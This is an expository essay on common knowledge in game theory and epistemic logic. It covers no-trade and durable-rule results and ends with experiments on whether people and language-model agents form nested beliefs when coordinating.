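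Ann and Bob both accept if each considers only their own information. Ann knows that the number is 3 or 4, so she thinks good conditions have a probability of 0.20/0.30, or 2/3. Bob knows that it is 2 or 3, and he gives bad conditions the same probability. Reasoning one step further doesn't change their decisions. Ann works out that if Bob looked only at his own information, he would accept whether the number was 3 or 4, so she learns nothing from his acceptance.

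Suppose instead that it is common knowledge that both draw every conclusion they can:

1. If the number is 1, Bob knows it, thinks good conditions 80% likely and refuses. If it is 5, Ann knows it and refuses for the corresponding reason.
2. So if Ann knows that the number is 1 or 2, she can infer from Bob's yes that it is 2. Good conditions then have a probability of only 25%, and she refuses. By the same reasoning, Bob refuses if he knows that the number is 4 or 5.
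3. So if Ann knows that the number is 3 or 4, she can infer from Bob's yes that it is 3, where good and bad conditions are equally likely. Bob can infer the same from her yes.

The bet can go ahead only if the number is 3, and then neither expects to gain. If they dislike risk even slightly, they both refuse.

This happens with every bet. Suppose the agents have a common prior, their gains from the bet never add up to more than zero, and it is common knowledge that everyone accepts expecting to gain. The proof that these assumptions conflict follows Aumann's agreement theorem, with expected gains in place of probabilities:

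1. Let P be the set of all reachable worlds. Agent i expects to gain at every world in P, so averaging over i's information cells, as in Aumann's proof, shows that i's expected gain given P is positive.
2. P is the same set for all the agents, so their expected gains given P add up to more than zero.
3. But their gains never add up to more than zero in any world, so their expected gains can't either.

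Milgrom and Stokey's own theorem is more general. It concerns traders who have already made every deal that would benefit them all, and who then receive private information. Their priors about the facts that affect their payoffs can differ, but they must agree on how likely each signal is given those facts. If it then becomes common knowledge that a trade is possible and that everyone likes it at least as much as not trading, everyone is indifferent to it, and strictly risk-averse traders do not trade. Different priors give traders no new reason to trade because they have already traded on those differences. Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

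Both results depend on common knowledge of acceptance. When the number is 3 and the agents consider only their own information, each knows that both accept. But Ann thinks the number may be 4. If it were, Bob would think it might be 5, and Ann would refuse at 5. So Ann doesn't know that Bob knows she accepts, and both can go on expecting to win.

### Why a surplus helps but may not be enough

The last step of the proof fails for Ann and Bob's joint plan, because their gains add up to 2 in good conditions. It can therefore be common knowledge that both accept and that each expects to gain 1.

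But a surplus alone does not guarantee acceptance. Suppose Ann offers to sell Bob her van, which is worth v to her and 20% more to him. She knows v, but he knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. A sale would always create a surplus. But if the price is 6, Ann agrees only when v is below 6, so when she is willing to sell, the van is worth on average 3 to her and 3.6 to Bob. He therefore refuses, as he would at any other price. Unlike in the joint plan, the low value that makes Ann willing to sell is bad for Bob, and a 20% surplus is too small to make up for it.

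### A rule that everyone votes to drop

Ann and Bob could adopt a decision rule that chooses a plan based on what each reports, instead of judging each proposal separately. Such a rule is useful only if it is incentive-compatible, meaning that nobody gains by lying when the others tell the truth. An incentive-compatible rule is incentive-efficient if no other such rule would make an agent better off in some private situation without making anyone worse off in any situation. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) shows by example that people may unanimously reject even an incentive-efficient rule.

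Ann and Bob can run into this when they choose a departure time. Ann has either a small or a large cargo, and Bob's headlights either work or are broken. All four combinations are equally likely, and each agent knows only their own situation. Their payoffs are:

| Departure | Ann, small cargo | Ann, large cargo | Bob, working lights | Bob, broken lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
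| Noon | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Dusk | 0 | 9 | 0 | −8 |

They adopt this rule:

| | Bob reports working lights | Bob reports broken lights |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reports a small cargo | Dawn | Noon |
| Ann reports a large cargo | Dusk | Noon |

Both would rather leave at dawn in the top right case, but the rule chooses noon there so that Bob has no reason to lie. If his lights work, telling the truth gets him dawn or dusk, worth 1 on average, and lying gets him noon, also worth 1. If the top right entry were dawn, lying would get him dawn or noon, worth 1.5 on average, so he would lie. Under the rule, no other possible lie benefits the liar.

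The rule is also incentive-efficient. Let S be the sum of both agents' payoffs over the four cases. Let L be what Bob gains by telling the truth rather than lying when his lights work, summed over Ann's two possible cargoes. Under an incentive-compatible rule, L can't be negative, so S is at most S + 2L. The most any departure can contribute to S + 2L in the four cases is 8, 0, 9 and 3 respectively, so S can't exceed 20. This rule reaches 20, so no incentive-compatible rule can make someone better off and nobody worse off, because that would raise S above 20.

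Suppose that after Ann and Bob each learn their own situation, someone proposes leaving at dawn regardless of the reports, and they vote on it. If Ann's cargo is small, she expects 1.5 from the rule and 2 from the proposal, so she votes yes. If it is large, she votes no. Bob can infer from her yes vote that her cargo is small. If his lights are broken, he then gains by leaving at dawn instead of noon. If they work, they would have left at dawn under the rule anyway, so he loses nothing by voting yes. So whenever Ann's cargo is small, both vote to drop the rule.

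The vote also does harm when Ann's cargo is large, because Bob learns this from her no vote. If his lights work, he now knows that they will leave at dusk if he tells the truth, so he reports broken lights and they leave at noon. Ann gets 4 instead of 9. Averaged over the four cases, their total payoff falls from 5 to 4.5.

Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if it can withstand such votes. In their procedure, as Legros (1989) describes it, a mediator proposes an alternative, the agents vote in secret, and the alternative replaces the rule only if everyone votes for it. The rule is durable if, for every possible alternative, there is an equilibrium with these features:

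- The alternative never passes.
- The agents report truthfully under the existing rule, whatever the vote has revealed.
- Any agent who would gain from the alternative, supposing that all the others had voted for it, votes for it.

The third feature is the condition B_i(Y → G_i) again. Without it, every rule could survive, because everyone might vote no, believing that a yes would change nothing. The departure rule is not durable. If Bob's lights are broken, he prefers dawn to noon whatever Ann is carrying, so he votes for the dawn proposal. This gives Ann a reason to vote for it when her cargo is small. But Holmstrom and Myerson prove that some rules are both efficient and durable.

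Legros objects that some poor rules are durable. In an example from their paper, each of two agents is of type a or type b, with equal probability. Decision A pays both of them 2. Decision B pays both 3 if their types match and nothing if they don't. The existing rule always chooses A. Under the alternative, a mediator asks both agents for their types and chooses B if the reports match and A otherwise, which would give each agent 2.5 on average if they told the truth. Yet the existing rule is durable, because in one equilibrium each agent expects the other to answer the mediator at random. The alternative would then be worth only 1.75 on average, so both vote against it.

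Legros finds it implausible that the two would settle on this equilibrium when both do better in another. He calls a rule strongly durable if, in a vote between it and any alternative, no equilibrium leaves any type of agent better off. This standard is more attractive, but he proves that such rules exist only under further assumptions, including that at least one agent's payoffs do not depend on the others' types.

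How much is lost also depends on how agents bargain. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (1985) confirms that information that leaks while agents negotiate over a rule can limit what they achieve. But it shows that at least one bargaining procedure gives them the same incentive-efficient results as committing before they learn anything private.

### When people can still back out after talking

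People often negotiate before signing an agreement, and they may refuse to sign because of what they hear. Green and Laffont (1987), in *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem*, study this for two people considering a joint venture. Each has private information about the venture's value, and good news for one is good news for the other. A decision rule is posterior implementable if each person is still content with the message they sent after hearing the other's. Green and Laffont treat the agreement as final only when it is common knowledge that both people are content in this sense.

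Exact reports generally fail this test. Suppose Ann and Bob are considering starting a delivery business. Each has privately researched half of the market and scored it from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. If the scores are x and y, the business is worth 2x + y − 1.75 to Ann and x + 2y − 1.75 to Bob. They plan to exchange scores and go ahead if both would gain. Ann's score is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.4, so she would gain 0.45 and he would lose 0.05. Once she hears his score, she wishes she had claimed a score of 1, because he would then have expected to gain 0.05.

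Ann and Bob do better if each says only yes or no, with yes meaning a score of at least 0.5. If Bob says yes, his score is 0.75 on average, so Ann, with score x, expects signing to give her 2x + 0.75 − 1.75 = 2x − 1. This is positive exactly when x is above 0.5. If Bob says no, her answer makes no difference. She therefore has no reason to change her answer, whatever her score. The same is true of Bob, so if both say yes, both still want to sign.

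This makes their decisions less accurate. If both scores are 0.5, they go ahead and each loses 0.25. If Ann's score is 0.45 and Bob's is 0.9, both would gain by going ahead, but Ann says no.

Green and Laffont prove that this crudeness is unavoidable in such two-person problems. Under a posterior implementable rule, the probability that the venture goes ahead can take essentially only two values, whatever the two people have observed. The boundary between the two regions is a staircase, with a single step in the delivery example. If the two people could bind themselves before talking, the probability could vary smoothly with what they knew. With fewer possible messages, people reveal less and have less reason to change their minds, but are less able to fit the decision to the facts.

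### What a refusal reveals

In these examples, a refusal ends the matter. But people who fail to agree often keep dealing with one another, and a refusal may change how the others treat the person who refused. *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (Cramton and Palfrey, 1990) studies a unanimous vote between a proposed arrangement and a status quo. Under the status quo, each person's payoff depends on what the others believe.

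One example is a proposed cartel in which the firm with the lowest costs would produce everything and the firms would share the revenue. If any firm refuses, they all go back to competing. Firms with low costs gain least from the cartel, so a refusal suggests that the firm's costs are low. Expecting that firm to produce a lot, its rivals cut their own output, which makes refusing more profitable. The cartel may therefore fail to win unanimous support, even if every firm would have joined had a refusal revealed nothing.

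A refusal can also harm the agent who makes it. In another example, a buyer and seller who reject a proposed deal can go to costly arbitration if both agree. A seller who values the object highly gains least from the deal, so a refusal suggests a high value. The buyer then expects less from arbitration and is less willing to pay for it. This gives the seller a reason to accept a deal they might otherwise refuse.

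Whether everyone accepts a proposal therefore depends on how it compares with what each agent would get by refusing, given what the others would infer from the refusal. Cramton and Palfrey require this inference to be consistent. When an agent unexpectedly refuses, the others look for a set of types who would gain by refusing if they were believed to belong to that set, while all other types would prefer the proposal. Dutta and Vohra (2001) apply a similar idea to groups, whose members can object together to a status quo on the basis of an event that they can credibly infer from the objection itself.

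### Knowing what the others want

Agents may also be unsure about one another's preferences. *Strategic voting and the logic of knowledge* (van Ditmarsch, Lang and Saffidine, 2013) models this with Kripke structures in which each world contains every voter's ranking of the options. Two worlds may contain the same rankings but differ in what the voters know about those rankings.

In one of their examples, again with the voters renamed, Ann and Bob each vote for one of four plans. If they vote for different plans, the winner is whichever comes first in the order 2, 1, 3, 4. Both rank the plans 4, 3, 2, 1 from best to worst, but Bob thinks Ann's ranking may be 1, 3, 2, 4. If he votes for plan 4 and she votes for plan 1, plan 1 wins, which is his worst outcome. Bob judges each vote by its worst possible result, so he votes for plan 2, which then wins however Ann votes, although both rank it third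 and plan 4 first. If Ann reveals her ranking before the vote, Bob votes for plan 4 and both get their favourite.

Much here depends on the logic's assumption that such announcements are true and that everyone knows they are. If Ann's favourite were really plan 1, she would gain by claiming it was plan 4, because Bob would vote for plan 4, she would vote for plan 1, and plan 1 would win. Bob therefore has good reason to doubt her. Doraszelski, Gerardi and Squintani analyse two players with private preferences who can talk before they vote, and find that talking conveys some but not all of their private information.

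Requiring unanimous acceptance makes Bob's vote much easier. Suppose plan 2 goes ahead unless Ann and Bob both accept a proposal to replace it. Bob can safely accept plan 4, his favourite, without knowing Ann's ranking, because if she dislikes it she will refuse and plan 2 will go ahead. But he still needs to know her ranking to decide what to propose. If plan 4 is also her favourite, he should propose it. If her favourite is plan 1, he should propose plan 3, which they both prefer to plan 2.

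Voters can also know that they could gain by voting insincerely without knowing how, much as the robber knew that some code would open the safe but not which one. In an example with three voters and four candidates, points for each position in a voter's ranking decide the winner. An honest vote gets the first voter her second choice. She considers two sets of rankings possible for the others, and in each case she could get her favourite elected by misreporting her own ranking. But the false ranking that works in the first case elects her third choice in the second, and the one that works in the second elects her last choice in the first, so she has no false ranking she can safely use. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that if a voter knows a false ranking that would succeed in every case she considers possible, truthful announcements can't take this knowledge away. But if she knows only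 that a false ranking might help and can't hurt, an announcement may rule out the cases in which it would have helped.

### What each kind of proposal requires

What agents must know before they all accept depends mainly on how their gains are related:

| Kind of proposal | What each agent must know or believe | What must be common knowledge | What another agent's yes reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination: all want the same outcome, and nobody has private information about its value | Which plan the proposal names, and that the others are likely enough to do their part | That they are all acting, if the plan must guarantee simultaneous action | That the other intends to take part |
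| Shared surplus with private information | That it will gain if everyone accepts, which requires some idea of how the others decide | That nobody wants to change their answer, if they can back out after talking | Good news if the same facts favour everyone, but possibly bad news if they don't |
| Opposed interests, as in a bet | That it will gain if everyone accepts | Nothing that makes acceptance possible: with a common prior, it can't be common knowledge that all accept expecting to gain | Bad news |

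In pure coordination, accepting a plan is easier than carrying it out. To carry it out, the agents need confidence in one another, a shared commitment or, if they are programs, a proof that all will cooperate.

When agents have opposed interests, they will all accept a proposal only if some assumption is not shared among them. They may have different priors that they have not already traded on, or one may doubt that the other has thought the matter through. But many apparent bets are not purely speculative. A farmer and a crop insurer may expect the same weather and still both benefit from a policy, because the farmer is more averse to the risk.

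Many proposals belong to more than one class. Ann and Bob each gain 1 if they carry out their plan in good conditions, but they may also have to agree on a fee that one pays the other. Any fee below 1 leaves both better off, but each would rather receive it than pay it. If Ann refuses an offer and Bob doesn't know how much she gains from the plan, he can't tell whether she refused because the fee would leave her worse off or because she hopes for a better offer.

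## Do people and AI agents form the beliefs the theory asks for?

The agents in these logics know every consequence of what they know. If Ann knows arithmetic and sees a 1,000-digit number, in the logic she knows its prime factors, even though her computer might not find them in her lifetime. Much of the theory depends on this assumption, called logical omniscience. The muddy children, the players in the electronic mail game and the bettors who refuse every bet draw each conclusion as soon as their information supports it, and expect the others to do the same.

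### How hard the reasoning is

One measure of what this demands is how hard it is for a computer to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning true at some world of some Kripke structure. A computer that can decide this can also decide whether a conclusion follows from some premises, because it follows exactly when the premises and the negation of the conclusion cannot all be true together.

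| Logic (S5 or KD45) | Complexity of satisfiability | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | NP-complete | As hard as for the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not" |
| Two or more agents | PSPACE-complete | As hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory |
| Two or more agents, with common knowledge or belief | EXPTIME-complete | In the worst case, every method takes exponential time |

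Richard Ladner proved the result for one agent with S5 knowledge in 1977, and Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses later extended his work to several agents and common knowledge.

Nesting knowledge operators adds nothing when there is only one agent, because K_a K_a g is equivalent to K_a g, but with two agents K_a K_b K_a g does not reduce to anything shorter. Common knowledge adds another difficulty, because a formula can then require a chain of worlds exponentially longer than the formula itself.

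Checking whether a formula is true in a particular structure is much easier. Even if the formula mentions common knowledge, the time needed is at most proportional to the size of the structure multiplied by the length of the formula, because the computer only has to find the reachable worlds. But structures can be very large. With 30 children who may each be muddy or clean, there are more than a billion worlds.

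### Information that an agent has but may not use

These results count against the theory only if K_i φ describes what an agent has worked out. Fagin and colleagues think it useful to ascribe knowledge "even to wires", which cannot reason. On this external reading, an agent knows whatever an ideal observer could infer from the agent's local state and a description of the system.

The proofs that some knowledge is necessary still hold on this reading. Moses's theorem that agents must know the preconditions of their actions assumes only that their local states determine what they do. If two generals always attack together, they have common knowledge of the attack even if neither has ever thought about what the other knows. Generals who don't reason at all are therefore no better at coordinating through an unreliable messenger than generals who reason perfectly.

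The external reading helps less when an agent has to use its knowledge. Bob can't follow an instruction such as "act when you know that conditions are good" if he can't tell whether he knows this. The arguments about payoffs also apply only to agents who draw the relevant conclusions, since a bettor who doesn't see why the other side's willingness to bet is bad news will accept the bet.

Logicians have therefore developed weaker notions of knowledge, several of which Fagin and colleagues cover. In the awareness approach, an agent explicitly knows φ only if φ follows from its information and the agent is aware of φ. In the algorithmic approach, an agent knows only what its algorithm can establish from its local state. These notions do not specify which conclusions a particular kind of agent will reach, and for people and language models, only experiments can determine that.

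### The baker, the butcher and the loudspeaker

People soon lose track of nested knowledge. Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the Watergate scandal, in which Dean doesn't know whether Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows about the burglary. People may still behave differently when something is common knowledge. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), by Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker, reports four experiments that tested this on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

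The Association for Psychological Science describes the design in *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*. Participants imagined that they were bakers. They could bake dinner rolls for a small, safe profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher's making hot dogs. The butcher would do so only if the price of hot dogs was high enough. The participants differed in how they learned the day's price:

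| Condition | What the baker knows | Bakers who chose hot dog buns |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | The price, but not whether the butcher knows it | About 10% |
| Shared knowledge, one level | That the butcher also knows the price | Just under half (both shared conditions together) |
| Shared knowledge, two levels | That the butcher also knows that the baker knows the price | Just under half (both shared conditions together) |
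| Common knowledge | That a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone | About 90% |

Perfect reasoners might have acted differently in the shared conditions. With one level, the butcher knows the price but not whether the baker knows it. Only 10% of bakers took the risk when they were in that position. If butchers are equally cautious, the baker should stick to rolls unless the larger profit is worth pursuing at a very small chance of success. With two levels, a butcher who reasons this way expects the baker to make rolls, so he does not make hot dogs either. By the same reasoning, no one acts in the electronic mail game, but nearly half of the participants took the risk. Their behaviour supports Lederman's view that people do not treat one another as perfect reasoners.

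The loudspeaker still made a large difference. If Bob were as likely to act as these participants, Ann would have about a 90% chance of success after a public announcement, above her threshold of 75%. After private messages, her chance would be below 50%.

Thomas and colleagues concluded that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category that lets them coordinate. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) reviews later studies that found the distinction in other settings. In one experiment, Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker had people sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" to judges they could see on a video feed. The singers were much more embarrassed if they believed the judges knew the singers could see them.

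### What people infer from a public event

Such experiments show that public information changes behaviour, but not that nested beliefs cause the change. Corals have no beliefs about one another, yet they release their eggs and sperm together by the light of the full moon. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) raises this objection to the earlier work and tests what people infer from a public event.

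In their first study, 60 people read short stories, such as one in which two neighbours, Edward and Sally, learn about a car crash. In the public version, they are gardening together and both see it. In another, Sally's roommate tells her about the crash and that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that she has heard. In a third, each secretly learns that the other knows. Participants then rated, on a scale up to 100, how certain they were that Edward was having various thoughts.

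In the public version, the average rating was 87.7 for the thought that a crash had happened. For thoughts with two, four and six levels of knowledge about knowledge, it was 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5, so certainty hardly fell after the second level. Participants were much less inclined to attribute deeply nested thoughts to Edward when the event was not public.

De Freitas and colleagues also showed participants a thought with 18 levels, which nobody could follow. They asked participants which of three commentators they agreed with: one who thought that Edward and Sally had such knowledge at any number of levels, one who thought they did not, and one who thought it was impossible to tell. In the public version, 63.3% chose the first commentator. In the version where only Sally knew about Edward, 23.3% did, although the story did not justify that answer.

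The second study used cartoons, in case people had trouble with the sentences rather than the ideas. Its 57 participants watched two security guards notice a coffee spill in a library. When the guards could see each other watching, 89.5% of participants endorsed the 18-level thought, compared with 17.5% when bookshelves hid the guards from each other. Even when the guards were hidden, the average rating for nested thoughts was between 30 and 36, though it should have been at the bottom of the scale.

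These results fit the fixed-point definition of common knowledge better than the infinite list. People seem to recognise that an event is public and infer that any number of levels would hold, without working through them. But the participants were judging fictional characters and had nothing to lose. Their errors could have serious consequences in a joint plan. If Ann mistakes private information for public information, she may act when Bob does not know she will.

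### Language models that have to choose the same word

A language model's local state includes its prompt and the conversation so far. On the external reading, the model therefore knows everything that follows from this text, given how the text came about. Tests measure how much of this knowledge the model uses.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, designed such a test around Schelling points, the options people settle on because they stand out. Two copies of the same model play people with given professions, such as a tailor and a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win only if they choose the same one without communicating. The words appear in random order, so the copies can't coordinate by both choosing the first.

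The study varied what the players knew about each other, and it determined in advance which word they should choose. The success rates below count only games in which both players chose that word.

| Condition | Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Both players | "Stitches", which relates to both professions | Nearly 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, under 50% for most models |
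| Asymmetric | Only the tailor | "Scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring | Nearly 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, around 20–30% for models generally |
| Zero knowledge | Neither player | "Bicycle", which relates to neither profession | 10–30% for most models when told to think about what the other player knew, and almost none otherwise |

Rocca and colleagues, who work at Google, tested 14 models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 12 open-weight models with between 1 and 31 billion parameters. Each model played 10 scenarios in all three conditions with three different prompts, for a total of 90 games per model and 1,260 overall. The prompts asked for an immediate answer, step-by-step reasoning, or reasoning about the other player's knowledge. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled in the zero-knowledge condition unless prompted to consider what the other player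 knew.

Two players who choose at random from four words match 25% of the time, but both choose one particular word only about 6% of the time. A success rate of 20–30% is therefore better than guessing but far below the 75% that Ann needs.

In the asymmetric condition, most failures came from the player who knew more. The tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches", overlooking that the surgeon did not know who the tailor was. The prompt stated this, but the model failed to use it. In many other games, the models' written reasoning correctly described what both players knew, but the models still chose different words.

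The asymmetric condition gives the clearest evidence that a model uses beliefs about another's knowledge, but success in it doesn't require deeply nested beliefs. The surgeon can succeed by choosing the word closest to surgery, and the tailor only has to realise that the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor. The study describes who knows what as common knowledge between the players, but the prompts spell out only the first few levels.

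The study has other limitations. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the scenarios and classified the models' reasoning, so the other models had to find the same associations as Gemini. Rocca and colleagues used only 10 scenarios and have not yet tested people on them. Nearly all the low scores come from small models, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest systems can do.

### A proposed test of common knowledge

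Tianqi Song, Botao Amber Hu, Jingshu Li and Yi-Chieh Lee ask whether groups of language models can form something close to common knowledge. Their paper, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), offers a framework and a planned experiment, but no data.

In the experiment, several agents would explore a grid, work out the colour of a key and unlock a door at the same moment. All their messages would go into a transcript that every agent can read. Song and colleagues would count the group as having approximate common knowledge of the colour when three things happen within a short period:

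- The agents have matching beliefs about the colour and about one another's beliefs.
- They acknowledge this to one another, for example with "I know that you know".
- No agent changes its beliefs about the colour for at least three turns.

A proposed experiment would compare agents that chat freely, agents told to state their own beliefs, and agents also told to state what the others believe and to acknowledge it. The last group is expected to do best, with at least 90% agreement in beliefs.

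This design could not easily show that the models have nested beliefs. An agent told to acknowledge what others know may write "I know that you know" because of the instruction. Also, if the set-up has every agent read the whole transcript, everything in it is common knowledge on the external reading before anyone acknowledges it. Song and colleagues plan to study partial and unreliable communication later. That would be more informative, because agents would have to distinguish what they have read from what the others have read.

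### Groups of models that must reach a consensus

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) summarises several studies of groups of models that discuss a question and try to agree. Wynn and colleagues found in 2025 that when models debate, pressure to agree can silence a minority that is right. Agashe and colleagues tested models on cooperative games such as Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The models did well when there was clear common knowledge but struggled when they had to reason more about other players' minds.

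Consensus under pressure is very different from the agreement in Aumann's theorem, where agents change their opinions because the others' opinions are evidence. If a model gives in merely because it is outnumbered, the group loses whatever information the model had. When such a model agrees to a joint plan, the others learn little about whether the plan is good.

It is also hard to tell why one group does better than another. Ao and colleagues, as reported by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, argue that most comparisons cannot settle this because the systems also differ in how much information they have, for instance through longer transcripts or more searches. Any gain may come from that information rather than from better coordination. To avoid this problem, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of organising agents that all used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the same tools, on 100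 questions from a prediction market. Exploratory results mainly distinguished the consensus-based arrangement from the other four, but no pairwise difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment measured the quality of forecasts, so it would not reveal nested beliefs.

### Putting an epistemic model beside the language model

A designer can have a separate program keep track of who knows what, instead of relying on a language model. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, explain one advantage. Older knowledge-based systems had a "Tell" operation, which added a fact to a database and resolved any conflicts with existing facts. Language models have no real equivalent. A fact in a prompt affects only the current conversation, and changing what a model learned in training is expensive. If Ann is a language model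 that learns of a plan in one conversation, Bob can't count on her to know about it in the next.

A simple form of this design exists for SAMI, an agent that recommends social connections to students on an online course at Georgia Tech. More than 11,000 people have used it. A paper in Alon and colleagues' volume describes a way for SAMI to correct its database when a student objects, for instance, that she was born in Seoul but lives in Atlanta. The database contains SAMI's beliefs about the student but not her beliefs about SAMI.

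*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, September 2026) proposes EPLA (Epistemic Probabilistic Language Agents), a design that uses epistemic logic itself. The language model proposes an action, and a program called the Guard permits it only if its preconditions hold in an exact record of what each agent knows. A separate component handles uncertain beliefs and can advise the language model, but it cannot overrule the Guard.

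The mathematics covers a much simpler setting. Each agent starts with one secret, and whenever two agents call each other, they exchange all the secrets they know. Suppose Ann may call Bob only if she doesn't know his secret. The Guard permits her first call, then refuses a second because she now knows Bob's secret.

Nasiri and colleagues give proof sketches for four results:

- Adding probabilities does not change the Guard's decisions about knowledge. An agent knows φ when it gives φ probability 1. Since every history that fits what the agent has observed has a positive probability, this happens exactly when φ is true in all of them.
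- For the same reason, the decisions stay the same if these probabilities change but remain positive.
- A computer can always determine whether the Guard should permit a call, provided that its precondition contains no knowledge about knowledge. The result gives no limit on how long this may take.
- If each step has at least a probability ε of bringing the agents closer to their goal, and no step takes them further away, the expected number of steps is at most the initial distance divided by ε. With a distance of 6 and an ε of 0.2, this is 30 steps.

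The paper reports no tests or results from an implementation, but it says that experiments are under way. Nobody has shown that a language model would choose helpful calls often enough for the last result to apply.

The third result also does not cover nested knowledge, common knowledge or probability thresholds, the conditions that matter most for a joint plan. It therefore does not apply to a Guard that lets Ann act only when she is 75% sure of success. A Guard that required knowledge would be too strict for her, because it would stop her from acting even when a single message is 99% likely to reach Bob.

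It may be possible to add common knowledge in this setting. The third result builds on *Common Knowledge in a Logic of Gossips* (Apt and Wojtczak, 2017), which proves that for two agents, and for statements without negation, common knowledge amounts to only four levels of "everyone knows". The paper also shows that two agents can have common knowledge before anybody has made a call. If Ann and Bob have not called each other, both know this, so it is common knowledge that Ann can have learned Bob's secret only from someone else, and therefore that if she knows his secret, a third agent knows it too.

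A Guard can make a group act as the theory requires even if the group's language models have no nested beliefs. On the external reading, the knowledge belongs to each agent as a whole, including its Guard. But this works only if the Guard's record is correct. If the record wrongly shows that Bob has received a message, the Guard will let Ann act alone.

### Coordinating without nested beliefs

Agents can coordinate without thinking about one another. Suppose Ann and Bob are copies of one language model, and each must choose between dawn and dusk. If the model's training leads it to choose dawn 95% of the time on this prompt, both copies choose dawn in about 90% of cases, even if neither attributes any beliefs to the other. Agents can also make the same choice because a shared prompt mentions dawn first or because one option stands out.

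Something similar happens with people. In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) had people play a coordination game after seeing random signals unrelated to the payoffs. When everyone saw the same public signal, they readily used it to coordinate. Private signals that were very similar to one another could also guide players' choices, even where following them was not an equilibrium.

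In Rocca and colleagues' experiment, both players were copies of the same model, so shared habits probably caused some matches. The study separates matches on the expected word from "accidental" matches on other words. When the prompts asked for explicit reasoning, accidental matches tended to become rarer, but only the most capable models reliably used the extra reasoning to coordinate successfully. Matches on the expected word can also have shallow causes, since some models chose "stitches" just because it relates to both professions, without considering what the other player knew.

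Better evidence of nested belief comes from changing what one agent knows about another while keeping the options and payoffs the same. Thomas and colleagues did this with the butcher and the baker, and Rocca and colleagues with their three conditions. To show that an agent distinguishes deeper levels, a test would also need cases where the right choice depends on the third or fourth level. Pairing different models, as Rocca and colleagues suggest for future work, would reduce the influence of shared training.

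Ann can sometimes rely on Bob without knowing why they coordinate. She needs a 75% chance of success, and a long record of successful coordination with him can justify that confidence. If both know the record and expect each other to rely on it, they may have common p-belief that the plan will succeed. But a record of two copies of the same model choosing dawn gives Ann little reason for confidence if a different model replaces Bob, or if only she has heard that the plan has changed to dusk.
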